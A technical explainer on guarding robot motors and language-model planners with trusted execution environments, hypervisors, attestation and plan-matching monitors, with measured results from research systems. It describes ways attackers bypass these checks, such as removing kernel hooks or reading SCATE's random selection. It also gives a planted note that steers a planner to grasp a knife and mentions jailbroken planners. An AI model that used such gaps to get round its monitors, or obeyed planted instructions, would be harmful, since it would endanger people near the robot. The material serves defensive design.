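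Several programs may also need the graphics processor at once, including the planner, the object detector and a vision-language-action model, but static partitioning assigns each device to a single partition. The builder can put all these programs in that partition, which removes the hypervisor's protection between them. Alternatively, one partition can run the graphics driver and serve the others, but then every program depends on a large and complicated driver. Heiser advises against using a Linux driver in a virtual machine for safety-critical devices, because so much code has to work correctly.

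Clocks and power supplies cause a less obvious problem because, as Martins and Pinto explain, the controls for different devices may sit in the same page of memory or belong to a separate management processor that does not distinguish between partitions. Letting the planner's partition set the graphics processor's speed might therefore also give it some control over hardware that the motors need.

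The most practical division puts everything that needs the graphics processor on one side and the motor controller on the other. The motor controller can then slow the arm to a stop if new targets arrive late or not at all. How well this works beside a busy language model is still uncertain, because Martins and Pinto's interfering workload used only ordinary processor cores, and Yen and colleagues list no graphics processor in their test hardware. Moving the planner to the cloud would remove its load from the robot's memory, but an onboard vision-language-action model would still compete with the motor controller.

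## How can a trusted execution environment guard the motors?

Jailhouse starts after Linux, so an intruder who already has root can alter the motor software first. Arm's TrustZone instead starts its TEE before any Linux code runs, and the TEE can hold a small program that checks commands on their way to the motors.

Researchers have tried using a trusted execution environment as a guard on rovers, drones, a robot arm, a syringe pump and a simulated car. But its checks can be slow, and a compromised Linux may be able to bypass them or stop them from running.

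### Two worlds on one processor

TrustZone divides a processor into a normal world and a secure world. Linux, ROS 2 and the planner's code run in the normal world. The secure world runs its own small operating system, often the open-source OP-TEE, and a few trusted programs. Both worlds share the same cores, but each core runs in one world at a time, and a single bit in a control register determines which.

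The hardware also divides memory and devices. In *Privaros* (2020), a design for delivery drones, the secure world boots first, so it can reserve part of the memory, and devices such as a timer or the connection to the motors, before it starts the normal world, where Linux runs. The hardware then blocks Linux from reading or writing any of these, even as root. The secure world can read Linux's memory, so the two sides can exchange data there.

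Suppose the cup-fetching robot has a speed check in its secure world. A command for the wheels would take this route:

1. A control program in Linux writes the speed it wants, say 0.4 metres a second, into memory that both worlds can read.
2. The Linux kernel executes a secure monitor call, an instruction that hands the core to a small, highly privileged program called the secure monitor.
3. The monitor saves the contents of Linux's registers, loads those of the secure world and switches the core over.
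4. The trusted program copies the speed into its own memory, so that Linux can't change it after the check, and compares it with a limit.
5. If the speed is acceptable, the secure world sends it to the motors. Otherwise it drops the command or sends a safe value.
6. The monitor restores Linux's registers, and Linux carries on.

### The motor bus has to belong to the secure world

The motor bus carries commands from the computer to the electronics beside the motors. On small robots it is often I2C, a simple two-wire link. The computer operates the bus by writing to particular memory addresses. If those addresses stay open to the normal world, an attacker who controls the Linux kernel can write a wheel speed straight to the bus without making the secure monitor call that triggers the check.

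An early design called Contego-TEE has this gap. In *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (Hasan, 2019), the checker runs inside OP-TEE, but the code that calls it is part of the Linux kernel's I2C driver. Ordinary programs can't avoid the check, because their requests to the bus go through that driver, and developers don't have to change their robot software. However, an attacker who can modify the kernel can remove the call to the checker. The paper's claim that attackers can't disable the protection even if they compromise the operating system is therefore true only of the checker itself.

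To close the gap, the secure world has to take exclusive control of the bus, so that Linux can only request movements. The secure world then needs its own driver, which adds to the trusted computing base, and Linux loses direct access to any sensor on the same wires. In *Ringmaster*, Habeeb and Chen (2026) found that drivers for I2C and similar links are often small and that well-tested open-source versions exist.

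Some robot arms take their commands over an ordinary network cable. Linux usually needs the network too, so the secure world can't have exclusive use of it. Instead, the secure world would have to sign each approved command with a key that Linux can't read, and the motor controller would have to reject unsigned commands.

Hardware support can also be incomplete. The Raspberry Pi 4, a popular board for small robots, has a TrustZone processor but lacks the memory protection that should go with it. Habeeb and Chen had to separate TrustZone's secure and normal worlds with a second layer of page tables, as a hypervisor does. A robot builder therefore needs to check that the whole chip enforces this separation, because a processor can support TrustZone without it.

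### From every command to a random half

Hasan tested Contego-TEE on a small commercial rover that followed a line on the floor. The checker used three rules from the manufacturer's control code: turn right if the rover is too far left, turn left if it is too far right, and otherwise go forward. Each rule also set a speed. When a command from Linux did not match the rules, the checker sent the correct one instead.

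Hidden malicious code then turned off one motor. The rover stopped making progress without Contego-TEE but kept following the line with it. In another test, the malicious code sent bursts of commands to speed up. The checker allowed one request every 200 milliseconds and ignored the rest, so the rover kept a steady speed.

Line-following is an easy case because three rules are enough to work out the correct command. No such list of rules exists for carrying a cup through a kitchen. A checker could still limit speed, force and position, but it usually couldn't supply the right movement.

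Contego-TEE added about 20 milliseconds to a command on average and 43 in the worst case, so a robot that sends several commands per cycle can run out of time. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (Hasan and Mohan, 2023) addresses this problem with SCATE, a system that checks only as many commands as the schedule allows and chooses them at random.

The rover used to test SCATE sent four commands in each 200-millisecond cycle, two for wheel speed and two for wheel direction. A trip to the secure world and back took about 66 milliseconds, so checking all four commands took 261 milliseconds and the controller missed its deadline. SCATE checked two of the four and finished in time.

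If SCATE always checked the same two commands, an attacker could forge the other two. It therefore picks which commands to check at random, and treats the choice as a game between the designer and an attacker who knows the odds. The designer gives each command a weight, and an optimisation program calculates how often to check each combination. In Hasan and Mohan's example, there are three commands and time to check two. If SCATE picks the three possible pairs 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, it checks each of two commands in 75% of cycles and the third in 50%.

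The rover's four commands form six possible pairs, and each command appears in three of them. If SCATE chooses each pair with equal probability and the attacker forges one command per cycle, the forgery escapes with probability 1/2. Five cycles take one second, and the chance that all five forgeries escape is (1/2)^5, or about 3%.

That figure is reassuring for detecting an attack, but less so for keeping every forged command from the motors. The tested version of SCATE blocked the forged commands it caught but did not stop the robot. If the attacker keeps sending them for the full second, the chance that at least one gets through is 31/32.

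A single forged command matters if later commands can't undo its effect. For example, a command to open the gripper drops the cup, whereas one that turns a wheel too fast for 200 milliseconds only pushes the rover slightly off course, which the next genuine command can correct.

### Four machines under attack

Hasan and Mohan ran SCATE with the controllers of four machines and planted forged commands in each. They repeated every test 1,000 times. The last column shows how many more cycles SCATE needed to catch the forgery than checking everything did.

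| Machine | Cycle | Commands checked | Forged command | Extra cycles: average (99th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 200 ms | 2 of 4 | Very high speed for one wheel | 1 (3) |
| Quadcopter flight controller | 200 ms | 2 of 5 | Wrong signal to one propeller | 2 (8) |
| Robot arm | 250 ms | 2 of 4 | Wrong angle, so the arm doesn't return to its start position | 3 (12) |
| Syringe pump | 300 ms | 3 of 7 | More fluid than permitted | 2 (8) |

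All four controllers missed their deadlines when every command was checked, but met them with SCATE. SCATE used 30% to 47% less processor time than checking every command, but 1.5 to 3.2 times as much as no checking.

For the robot arm, 12 cycles last three seconds, which is long enough to do a lot of damage. The delay is also longer than expected from the simple calculation. With an even choice of pairs, a forgery would survive 12 cycles in a row only about once in 4,000 attempts, so SCATE probably favoured some pairs over others.

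The researchers designed each check to recognise the attack they had planted. The arm's check was a maximum angle, and the pump's was a count of how often the motor pushed. The results therefore show how quickly SCATE catches a forgery that its rules cover, but not how many real attacks the rules would miss.

Hasan and Mohan argue that physical inertia makes the delay tolerable. In their simulation, an attacker turned off a drone's propellers during the climb, at the highest point and during the descent. SCATE detected each attack within eight cycles, and the drone lost a little height but did not crash. In practice, safety would depend on the altitude. The flight controller runs five cycles a second, so eight cycles last 1.6 seconds, and a drone with no thrust would fall about 12 metres in that time.

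A more serious weakness is that SCATE appears to make its random choice in the normal world, with a standard C random number generator, and enters the secure world only for the selected commands. An attacker who controls the program could read the choice in advance or change it. Linux also sends the unchecked commands directly, so it must still have access to the motor bus. The odds of 1/2 therefore apply only to an attacker who can forge commands but can't interfere with the selection.

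The paper acknowledges that an attacker can forge the unchecked commands and suggests two improvements as future work. One is to send all commands through the secure world but check only some of them. The other is to collect several commands and check them in a single trip to the secure world. The second looks especially promising because the trip accounts for most of the checking time. One trip for all four of the rover's commands should take little more than 66 milliseconds, so none would need to go unchecked.

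### Bounds from control theory

SCATE's rules check each command separately, whereas *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the machine as a whole is behaving the way its controller should make it behave. The researchers tested it on a car's anti-lock brakes, which have the same kind of control loop as a robot's joints.

If such a loop is stable, the value it controls approaches the target, and any overshoot dies away. For loops that meet certain mathematical conditions, engineers can calculate a band that the value should stay inside:

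target ± e^(−ωξt)

Here *t* is the time in seconds, *ω* describes how fast the system responds and *ξ* how strongly it damps oscillations. If *ω* times *ξ* is 10, the band extends 1 unit either side of the target at the start, 0.37 units after 0.1 seconds and 0.05 units after 0.3 seconds. Engineers know *ω* and *ξ* when they design the system, so the secure world can store the band where an attacker can't alter it.

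The controller runs outside the secure world. Longari and colleagues point out that moving it inside would make the trusted code larger and harder to verify, and that every software update would have to change the secure world. CyFence keeps only three parts in the secure world. The first receives the sensor data and stores the controller's settings. The second checks that the controller's result arrives on time and that the system stays inside the band. The third takes over when a check fails, for example by switching to a simple spare controller with no network connection.

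In the braking test, the controller regulated wheel slip, which measures how much a wheel skids. The correct target was 0.12. The simulated attacker changed this target while the car braked from 126 to 18 kilometres an hour.

| Target | Braking distance without CyFence | With CyFence | Time to detect the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (no attack) | 62.87 m | 62.87 m | – |
| 0.1 | 63.63 m | 63.56 m | 0.88 s |
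| 0.5 | 71.87 m | 64.20 m | 0.29 s |
| 0.9 | 90.68 m | 63.87 m | 0.18 s |

The worst attack added almost 28 metres to the braking distance, and CyFence reduced the added distance to one metre. CyFence took longest to detect the mildest attack, which hardly affected the car. Longari and colleagues argue that an attack that stays inside the band doesn't need a response, because the brakes still work.

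This argument is weaker for a robot arm. A gripper can stay close to its expected path and still hit a hand or a kettle beside the cup. An arm also gets a new target for every movement, whereas engineers set the target for brakes in advance. If the arm's targets come from Linux, an intruder there can change them, and the band will move with them. The secure world would need separate limits on the targets, such as areas the gripper must never enter.

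CyFence also trusts the sensor data that arrives over the car's network. False readings like those in the September 2026 attack on the Franka arm could make a dangerous movement appear inside the band.

### What a trip to the secure world costs

The table compares the delay in these designs with the one-millisecond cycle of a motor loop like the one in the *Jiao* robot arm.

| Design | Where it ran | Added time | Equivalent in 1 ms motor cycles |
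|---|---|---|---|
| SCATE | Raspberry Pi 3 with Linux and OP-TEE | About 66 ms per check | 66 |
| Contego-TEE | Raspberry Pi 3 with Linux and OP-TEE | 20 ms per command on average, 43 ms at worst | 20 to 43 |
| SCATE, small version | Simulated microcontroller | 2 ms per switch between worlds | 2 |
| CyFence, calculating the band | Real microcontroller | 0.502 ms per cycle | 0.5 |
| CyFence, looking the band up in a table | Real microcontroller | 0.027 ms per cycle | 0.03 |

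A SCATE check took about three times as long as a Contego-TEE check, although both systems ran on the same model of board with the same versions of Linux and OP-TEE. Most of the extra time probably comes from SCATE calling the secure world from an ordinary program, through several layers of standard software, whereas Contego-TEE calls it from inside the Linux kernel.

Microcontrollers have a simpler version of TrustZone, in which a program enters the secure state by calling a function in a specially marked area of memory. Switching worlds can be very fast. On CyFence's microcontroller, entering the secure state took 4 microseconds and leaving it took 8. Almost all of the remaining time went on calculating the band, until Longari and colleagues replaced the calculation with a table.

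A designer has to plan for worst-case timing as well as the average, and Contego-TEE's worst case was more than twice its average. The finding that secure monitor calls make timing less predictable partly motivated *MINITEE*, a TEE for small real-time systems.

A fast motor loop therefore shouldn't call a Linux-based TEE for each command. The designer can put the check on a microcontroller beside the motors, or run the whole time-critical program in the secure world so that it doesn't switch worlds for every command. The second option works only if that program is guaranteed processor time.

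### Getting the secure world to run on time

In an ordinary TEE, the trusted program runs only when Linux calls it. An attacker who controls Linux can stop those calls, kill the control program or slow down the processor. The TEE's code and secrets remain safe, but if the secure world has exclusive control of the motor bus, the motors receive no new commands. An arm with brakes may be able to stop safely, but a drone may fall.

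Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *RT-TEE*, designed a TEE that also guarantees availability. It needs three things from the hardware:

- a timer that Linux can't switch off, which returns control of the processor to trusted software at set times;
- a clock that Linux can't alter, so that the secure world knows how much time has really passed;
- control over which devices and settings Linux can reach.

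The trusted software includes a simple scheduler that divides processor time between the two worlds and another that schedules the critical tasks. Linux uses its own, much more complicated scheduler for everything else. If the Linux scheduler fails or is compromised, the critical tasks still get their processor time.

A task can also miss its deadline because it can't reach a device in time. One part of RT-TEE checks which device and settings an untrusted program requests. Another limits how long the program can occupy a shared connection. Without that limit, a compromised camera program could block the motor bus by using it constantly.

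Drivers are another problem because a full driver can add a lot of code to the secure world. RT-TEE records the messages a driver sends during routine operations and replays them when a critical task needs the device. This works because a control program tends to repeat the same few operations. According to *Real-time Availability in Safety-Critical Cyber-physical Systems* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2024), full-featured drivers for untrusted requests run in a sandbox inside the TEE.

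*Demo* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a demonstration in which the attacker controlled Linux on a simulated drone. The attacker halved the processor's speed while the drone was working out its position from sensor data recorded in a machine hall. The critical program still received its usual share of processor time, but it could do only half as much work in it. With ordinary OP-TEE, the position error grew to more than three metres, enough to send the drone into the machinery. RT-TEE blocked changes to the processor's speed while critical tasks were running, and the error stayed small. The attacker did not read or change anything in the secure world in either case.

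The researchers also tested RT-TEE on a simulated rover, a simulated plane, and both simulated and real quadcopters. FOSDEM's *Keeping safety-critical programs alive when Linux isn’t able to* describes a related project that adds a real-time scheduler to OP-TEE.

### Ringmaster: using Linux without waiting for it

A program in the secure world has no direct access to most of Linux's useful features, including its file system and network connections. Moving these features into the secure world would greatly enlarge the trusted computing base. But if a trusted program sends Linux a request to transmit a message and waits for the answer, Linux can stop the program by not replying.

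*Ringmaster* avoids this problem with io_uring, a Linux feature that lets programs make requests without waiting for the results. The program and Linux share two queues in memory. The program adds a request to one queue, keeps working, and later checks the other for the result. On a drone, the secure program could ask for new instructions from the ground and keep steering whether or not any arrive.

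At the start of each turn, the secure program handles data from its own devices. It then reads a limited number of replies from Linux, so that a flood of them can't keep it busy, and gives up the rest of its time. Anything in the shared memory may be false or may change at any moment, so Ringmaster's own code never loops or waits indefinitely because of what Linux writes there.

A secure timer interrupts Linux regularly, and a real-time scheduler gives each secure program a fixed budget of processor time. Habeeb and Chen define the resulting guarantee as a game. A secure program has to send a valid message to a device within a time *T*, but Linux holds the message. The program needs at most half of *T* to check and send it. If Linux delivers a valid message in the first half of *T*, the program has to send that message on time. Otherwise, the program can send a backup. If *T* is 20 milliseconds,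 for example, a robot could wait 10 milliseconds for a new route and, if none arrives, send a command to slow down.

The team built a drone to test this. A separate autopilot kept it stable, while a Raspberry Pi 4 planned its path and sent commands to the autopilot over a serial cable. In the unprotected version, any program on the Raspberry Pi could crash the drone by sending a command to disarm it. Ringmaster gave the serial connection to the secure world, where the path planner ran. The planner received its goals from the ground through Linux, but encryption stopped Linux from reading or changing them.

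In a second test, an obstacle appeared on the drone's route, and the planner had to detect it with a laser sensor and steer around it. When the planner ran as an ordinary Linux program, an attacker could kill it mid-flight, and the drone failed the test. With Ringmaster, the drone avoided the obstacle every time, even when the researchers killed the planner's helper process in Linux, used up the system's resources or crashed Linux.

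The protection had little effect on large data transfers. Ringmaster's throughput was between 0% and 3% lower than that of a comparable Linux program:

| Task | Linux | Ringmaster |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 947 MiB/s | 937 MiB/s |
| Writing a file | 826 MiB/s | 804 MiB/s |
| Receiving data over the network | 111 MiB/s | 111 MiB/s |

Small requests slowed down more, taking 1.2 to 3.5 times as long on average. These delays were usually a few millionths of a second, but one file deletion took 4.1 milliseconds, or about four cycles of a fast motor loop. Requests to Linux are therefore better suited to logs and new goals than to motor commands. The researchers also gave the secure program its own processor core during these measurements, and a busy robot might not have one to spare.

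Habeeb and Chen present Ringmaster as an alternative to hypervisors such as Jailhouse. They argue that a dedicated core can take 25% to 50% of a small chip's processing power, and that changing one partition's software may require rebuilding the whole system. Ringmaster can share a core between the two worlds and lets the secure program use familiar Linux functions. But its operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, nearly three times as many as seL4, and has not been mathematically proven correct.

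The guarantee also does not cover competition for caches and memory bandwidth, which can slow a secure program just as it slows one in a hypervisor's partition. It does not cover flaws in Ringmaster itself or attackers with physical access to the chip either.

### From research designs to robots with a language model

Habeeb and Chen observe that deployed systems seem to use TEEs mostly for secure boot and cryptography, and cite a security document from the drone maker DJI as an example. Privaros also uses its TEE this way. Its secure world holds the drone's private key and provides attestation, while ROS and all the drone's applications run in the normal world. This arrangement can reveal an altered kernel when the drone starts, but if someone takes over the kernel in flight, the TEE does not check the commands Linux sends to the motors.

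They attribute the lack of wider use to a trade-off between software support and guaranteed timing. TEEs that easily run existing software leave Linux in control of timing, while those that guarantee timing offer few of the functions developers expect. Ringmaster is an attempt to provide both, but in January 2026 it was still a prototype that required changes to the Linux kernel.

None of these tests used a language model, but Ringmaster's drone has the structure best suited to one. A language-model planner in Linux or in the cloud could send goals such as "go to the kitchen", while a program in the secure world chose a safe path and controlled the wheels. A jailbroken planner could then pick a bad destination but couldn't drive the robot into an obstacle that the secure program's own sensor had detected. The arm would be harder to protect this way, because finding and grasping a cup takes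 far more software than avoiding a wall.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes two checks designed for language-model-controlled robots. One gate compares each action with a signed description of the original mission, including the objects, areas and times it covers. The other checks that the action is physically safe, and the robot moves only if the action passes both. On the cup errand, the mission gate could reject picking up a knife even if the movement itself was safe. Both gates would be good candidates for the secure world, since an intruder with root could switch off a gate that runs as an ordinary Linux program.

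## Can the language model or its safety checks run in a trusted execution environment?

A gate that compares a command with a signed mission can be small enough to fit in the secure world. A language model is much harder to fit, since one with 8 billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes. Researchers have still run models inside TEEs, on small boards like those in robots and on data-centre servers, though safety was not always their aim.

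Model developers want to keep secret the weights, which are the trained numbers that make up a model. Weights can cost millions of dollars to produce, and an intruder with root access can copy them. Owners want to keep camera images and voice recordings private. Preventing injuries requires integrity, which means that the intended model and safety checks are the ones running. Only integrity directly affects physical safety. If a thief copies the weights from a household robot, the manufacturer loses money, but the robot works as before.

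Keeping a model's weights secret makes some attacks harder. In *TEE-X*, Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) report that attacks with altered images succeeded against an image classifier 99.4% of the time when the attacker had its weights and 60% of the time when the attacker didn't. A robot that misread 60% of altered images would still be dangerous.

### Fitting a model into the secure world

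TrustZone works well for small jobs such as storing keys. It can protect only a few regions of memory, often eight, and each must be unbroken. Linux scatters its data, so clearing a large region means moving whatever is in the way. In *FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this on a small board with 16 gigabytes of memory. Clearing 8 gigabytes took 6.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for an ordinary request for the same amount. Reserving the memory permanently avoids the wait but leaves less for everything else. In their test, it cut a database's throughput by 43%.

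Speed is the other obstacle. Many small boards have a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip built to run neural networks. An 8-billion-parameter model needed 1.9 seconds of computation to produce its first token (a word or word fragment) on the NPU in the normal world, but 30 seconds on the main processor in the secure world. Linux usually controls the NPU because the NPU's driver runs there, and moving a full driver into the secure world would greatly enlarge the trusted computing base.

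Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) explain in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that TrustZone has no built-in way to extend its protection to the memory on a separate graphics card. On NVIDIA's Jetson boards the graphics processor is part of the main chip, but Wilson and colleagues still avoided using it because this could have exposed the model's weights and intermediate results.

### Results on small boards

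Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, found ways around both obstacles. Their system loads the encrypted weights in the order the model uses them, so it can decrypt later layers while it computes earlier ones. It also splits the NPU driver. Linux keeps the roughly 60,000 lines of code that handle functions such as scheduling and power, while about 1,000 lines in the secure world start the protected computations. Before each computation, the secure world locks Linux out of the NPU and checks that no earlier Linux job is still running.

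TEE-X makes the model smaller instead. Wilson and colleagues replaced most of the large tables of weights in an image classifier with pairs of much thinner ones, keeping more detail in the layers that most affected accuracy. They also used processor instructions that handle four numbers at once. The classifier then ran entirely on one ordinary processor core in the secure world. Its accuracy on a simple set of small pictures fell from 97.3% to 96.5%. On a harder set with 1,000 categories, the accuracy of a similar version fell from 79.7% to 76.4%.

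Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) wanted to run models in the secure world without rewriting them. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, they compiled an image classifier to WebAssembly, which can also confine a planner's code, and ran it in OP-TEE. The device keeps the model's decryption key in its fuses, so it can start the model without an internet connection.

| System | Hardware | Model | Slowdown |
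|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | Orange Pi 5 Plus | Four language models, 1.0 to 7.9 GB | First token 5% to 28% later, and later tokens 1% to 5% slower, than an unprotected model loaded from storage |
| TEE-X | Jetson AGX Xavier | Image classifier, shrunk from 83 to 3.5 MB | 1.08 seconds, compared with 1.02 on the graphics processor and 4.43 for the original model in the TEE |
| WebAssembly in OP-TEE | Jetson AGX Orin | Image classifier, 13.6 MiB | 6% slower than the same WebAssembly on Linux, and about twice as slow as ordinary machine code on Linux |

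The measured slowdown depends heavily on what the protected system is compared with. TZ-LLM's figures look good partly because the unprotected model also had to load from storage. Compared with a model already in memory, the first token came up to 8.5 times later with short prompts, but only 13% to 19% later with 512-token prompts. The smaller delay is probably more relevant to robots, because a robot's planner usually receives a long description of the scene. TEE-X nearly matched a graphics processor, but one second is slow for a graphics processor to classify a single small picture. A better-tuned comparison would probably show a larger gap.

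Wu and colleagues' FlexServe shows that the memory obstacle is shrinking. It uses second-stage page tables, as Jailhouse does, to protect memory in small scattered pieces. It produced the first token 2.4 times faster on average than an optimised TrustZone design. Arm also has a newer technology that protects whole virtual machines, and Forough and colleagues cite a 22% overhead for using it to run models on a device.

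None of these boards was controlling a robot, and the designs leave gaps that matter more on a robot than on a phone. Wu and colleagues state that FlexServe, like existing TrustZone systems, cannot stop an intruder from reading or changing what a Linux program sends to the model or receives from it. If the camera driver and motor software run in Linux, an intruder with root access can view and alter the camera images and replace the model's plan without accessing the protected model.

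Neither TZ-LLM nor FlexServe is designed to guarantee that the model runs on time. In Vandenberghe and colleagues' design, the model can take memory that other trusted programs need. On a robot, those programs might include the one that checks motor commands.

### How long a robot can wait for an answer

In HexaShell, which controls robot arms with short pieces of Python, a request to the planner took about 16 seconds on average, so a first token that arrives 28% later would be acceptable. Running the model on the main processor alone would be too slow. In Wang and colleagues' unoptimised TrustZone setup, an 8-billion-parameter model took 164 seconds just to process a 512-token prompt, so a robot would wait almost three minutes before it began to plan.

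Vision-language-action models vary much more in speed. *Embodied.cpp* (2026) cites one that runs 32 times a second on a desktop graphics card, which allows 31 milliseconds for each answer. *Lite VLA* (2025) describes another that needs 11.1 seconds per answer on a Raspberry Pi 4. The robot using the slower model keeps moving between answers because each answer contains a queue of movements, called an action chunk.

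According to *vla.cpp* (2026), a robot carries out part of a chunk of movements before it looks again. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) uses chunks of 50 movements. If a robot performs 25 of them at 25 a second, the model has one second to prepare the next chunk. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists ways to hide the model's delay, such as computing the next chunk during the current one and predicting where the robot will be when the new chunk begins.

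Queues keep the motion smooth, but the robot then acts on an old picture. A hand can move in front of the gripper in less than a second, so a robot with a slow protected model also needs a fast check near the motors.

### Protecting the checks instead

The planner can run outside the TEE if the robot treats all of the planner's output as untrusted. *AuthGuard-R*, the design with one gate for the mission and another for physical safety, leaves the planner outside its trusted computing base. The trusted parts include both gates, the keys, a clock, an emergency controller and the software that estimates the state of the robot and its surroundings. The design's guarantees no longer apply if an attacker compromises the mission gate.

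Most of these parts could be small. Estimating the robot's surroundings is harder, because the software may have to process camera images. Safety checks also vary in size. Huang and colleagues describe both lightweight filters that apply fixed rules just before an action and systems in which a second language model judges the plan. A filter could fit in TrustZone, but a large judge model would have the same memory problem as the planner. So would guardrails such as RoboGuard, which relies on what *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) calls a "root-of-trust LLM".

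Another approach is to run the model outside the TEE and check its arithmetic. Forough and colleagues describe Slalom, an earlier system in which a TEE sends large matrix multiplications to an untrusted graphics processor and verifies the results. Checking a result takes much less work than computing it. These checks could reveal that an intruder had altered the computation. However, Slalom was not a robot system, and the TEE would still need genuine sensor data.

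### Protecting a planner in the cloud

Memory is less of a problem in a data centre. A hypervisor can normally read everything in the virtual machines it runs. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory, so the hypervisor and the cloud company's staff can't read the robot's camera images. The graphics processor needs similar protection because it does most of the model's computation. NVIDIA's H100 can protect its own memory, and it encrypts data travelling to and from the main processor.

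Forough and colleagues report that this protection reduces an H100's throughput by 4% to 8%. If the delay rose by the same proportion, a 16-second request would take at most 1.3 seconds longer. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, measured an overhead of 1% to 3% on the newer B200, but 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Part of the overhead is fixed for each operation the main processor starts, and this part matters less when the server handles many requests together. A server reserved for a single robot could therefore have a higher overhead than these figures suggest.

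*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that also found a delay when a protected server swaps one model for another. Starting a confidential virtual machine for an agent took about 18 seconds in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), so an operator would want one running before the robot needs a plan.

### Attestation and the encrypted channel

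Encryption alone doesn't tell the robot which software is at the other end. Attestation supplies that evidence. For a robot with a cloud planner, it could work like this:

1. **Measure.** When the protected machine starts, the hardware records a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. That software can then hash the model's weights and any adapters.
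2. **Sign.** The robot sends a random number that it has never used before. The server returns a report containing the hashes, the robot's number and the fingerprint of a public key created inside the TEE. The hardware signs the report with a key that the server's operating system cannot read.
3. **Verify.** The robot checks that the signature leads back to a certificate it trusts, such as the chip maker's. It also checks that the hashes match the approved software and that the random number is its own.
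4. **Release keys.** The robot opens an encrypted channel with the public key from the report and sends the key to its camera stream. The model's owner can use the same procedure before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

The public key ties the attestation to the robot's encrypted connection, so that only the approved software can read the robot's messages or answer them. Without it, an attacker on the network could pass along a genuine report from a server running the approved software while directing the robot's connection to a different server. This would prevent tampering like that in the vacuum-robot attack. Ordinary authenticated encryption should prevent it too, but attestation also protects against someone who controls the rest of the server.

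Neither protects data before the robot encrypts it, so an intruder in the robot's Linux system can still forge sensor data, as in the attack on the Franka arm. Terminating the channel in the robot's own secure world would protect the commands the robot receives, but not the camera images it sends.

Forough and colleagues also warn that a cloud operator could return a protected machine to an older state. The software would still pass attestation, but a no-go area that the owner added yesterday might be missing. To detect this, the robot would need its own record of the latest version of the settings.

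### Proof that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to safety checks. It considers a developer who advertises a guardrail but skips it or runs an altered version. In the proposed system, a public program containing the guardrail runs in a TEE and handles everything that goes into or out of the developer's private agent. The signed report contains a hash of this program and a hash of the request and response. A user can therefore confirm that the response came from an agent behind that guardrail, without seeing how the agent works.

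They tested the system with a software agent on Amazon's cloud, not with a robot. Verification caught all 10 attempts to alter the guardrail's code and all 200 attempts to alter either the report or the response.

Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and each report added 98 milliseconds. Renting the computer cost about 18 times as much per hour as renting a small ordinary server, mainly because the TEE needed more memory. The delay would be acceptable for a planner but too long for a fast motor loop.

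The robot's motor gateway could reject any plan that lacks a valid attestation report. It would have to check the report before the robot moves, because a later check could help investigators but not prevent harm.

Jin and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, so a valid report can accompany a harmful answer. Users can recognise the guardrail's hash only if its code is public, but public code also lets a malicious developer practise getting past it. If the private agent can run its own commands inside the TEE, it may bypass the guardrail. They suggest restricting the agent to prompts, which would prevent a code-writing planner from running its programs in the TEE.

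The tests also sent every model request, including those to Llama Guard, to outside services. The report proved that the program made the call, but users still had to trust the service that answered. Proof of the model itself would require running it in a TEE as well.

### Comparing each step with an approved plan

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, check the agent's actions against a plan. They designed KNOX for regulators who want to test AI systems before release. A planner reads the user's request and writes an ordered list of expected function calls before the agent sees any outside content. A second model then carries out the task. Before each call, a monitor in the TEE compares two hashes:

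H(proposed call) = H(expected call at this step)

Any change to the function, its arguments or its place in the order changes the result, and the monitor blocks the call. For the cup errand, the list might be "go to kitchen, grasp cup, return, hand over". If the robot read a note on the counter with an instruction to bring a knife, the call "grasp knife" would not match the list.

In tests with simulated software tools such as email and shopping, the monitor blocked every attempted deviation from the plan. This follows from exact matching, so it is little evidence of how well a robot would cope with surprises. The monitor and its records added 19 to 41 milliseconds to a whole run, less than 1% of its duration. Writing the plan took at least 4.6 seconds.

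Code inside a permitted tool can still make system calls that the monitor does not detect. In 100 tests of forbidden system calls, the monitor alone stopped 74%, and adding seccomp and Landlock raised this to 100%.

KNOX needs a server processor with Intel TDX and an H100 GPU, so as built it can't run on a robot. But checking each step against the list doesn't require a language model. A cloud planner could sign the list, and a small program in the robot's secure world could do the checking.

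Exact matching would cause problems in a real kitchen because the planner can't list the cup's coordinates before the robot has seen the cup, and a second attempt after a failed grasp would not be on the list. The list would have to name objects and allow a fixed number of retries, while other software chose the precise movements. If the cup turned out to be in the dishwasher, the robot would need a new plan based on what it had just seen, which would create another opportunity for a malicious note to influence the planner. The robot would also need a safe response to a blocked step, especially if it was already holding hot tea.

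The monitor's records may be useful even without the strict matching. KNOX links its log entries with this formula:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, i, mᵢ)

Here *mᵢ* is the hash of entry *i*, and *cᵢ₋₁* is the result from the entry before it. Removing or altering an entry changes the final result, which the TEE signs. After an accident, an investigator could use such a log to establish which commands the planner sent and which the monitor blocked. The log would not show whether the arm moved as commanded.

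### Why an attested model can still obey a jailbreak

Attestation covers the program and weights that the machine loaded. A jailbreak arrives later, as part of a request, and changes neither, so a model jailbroken into delivering a bomb has the same hash as one planning to fetch a cup. Forough and colleagues write that a TEE will faithfully carry out flawed behaviour, and that remote attestation can't establish whether a model's goals are safe.

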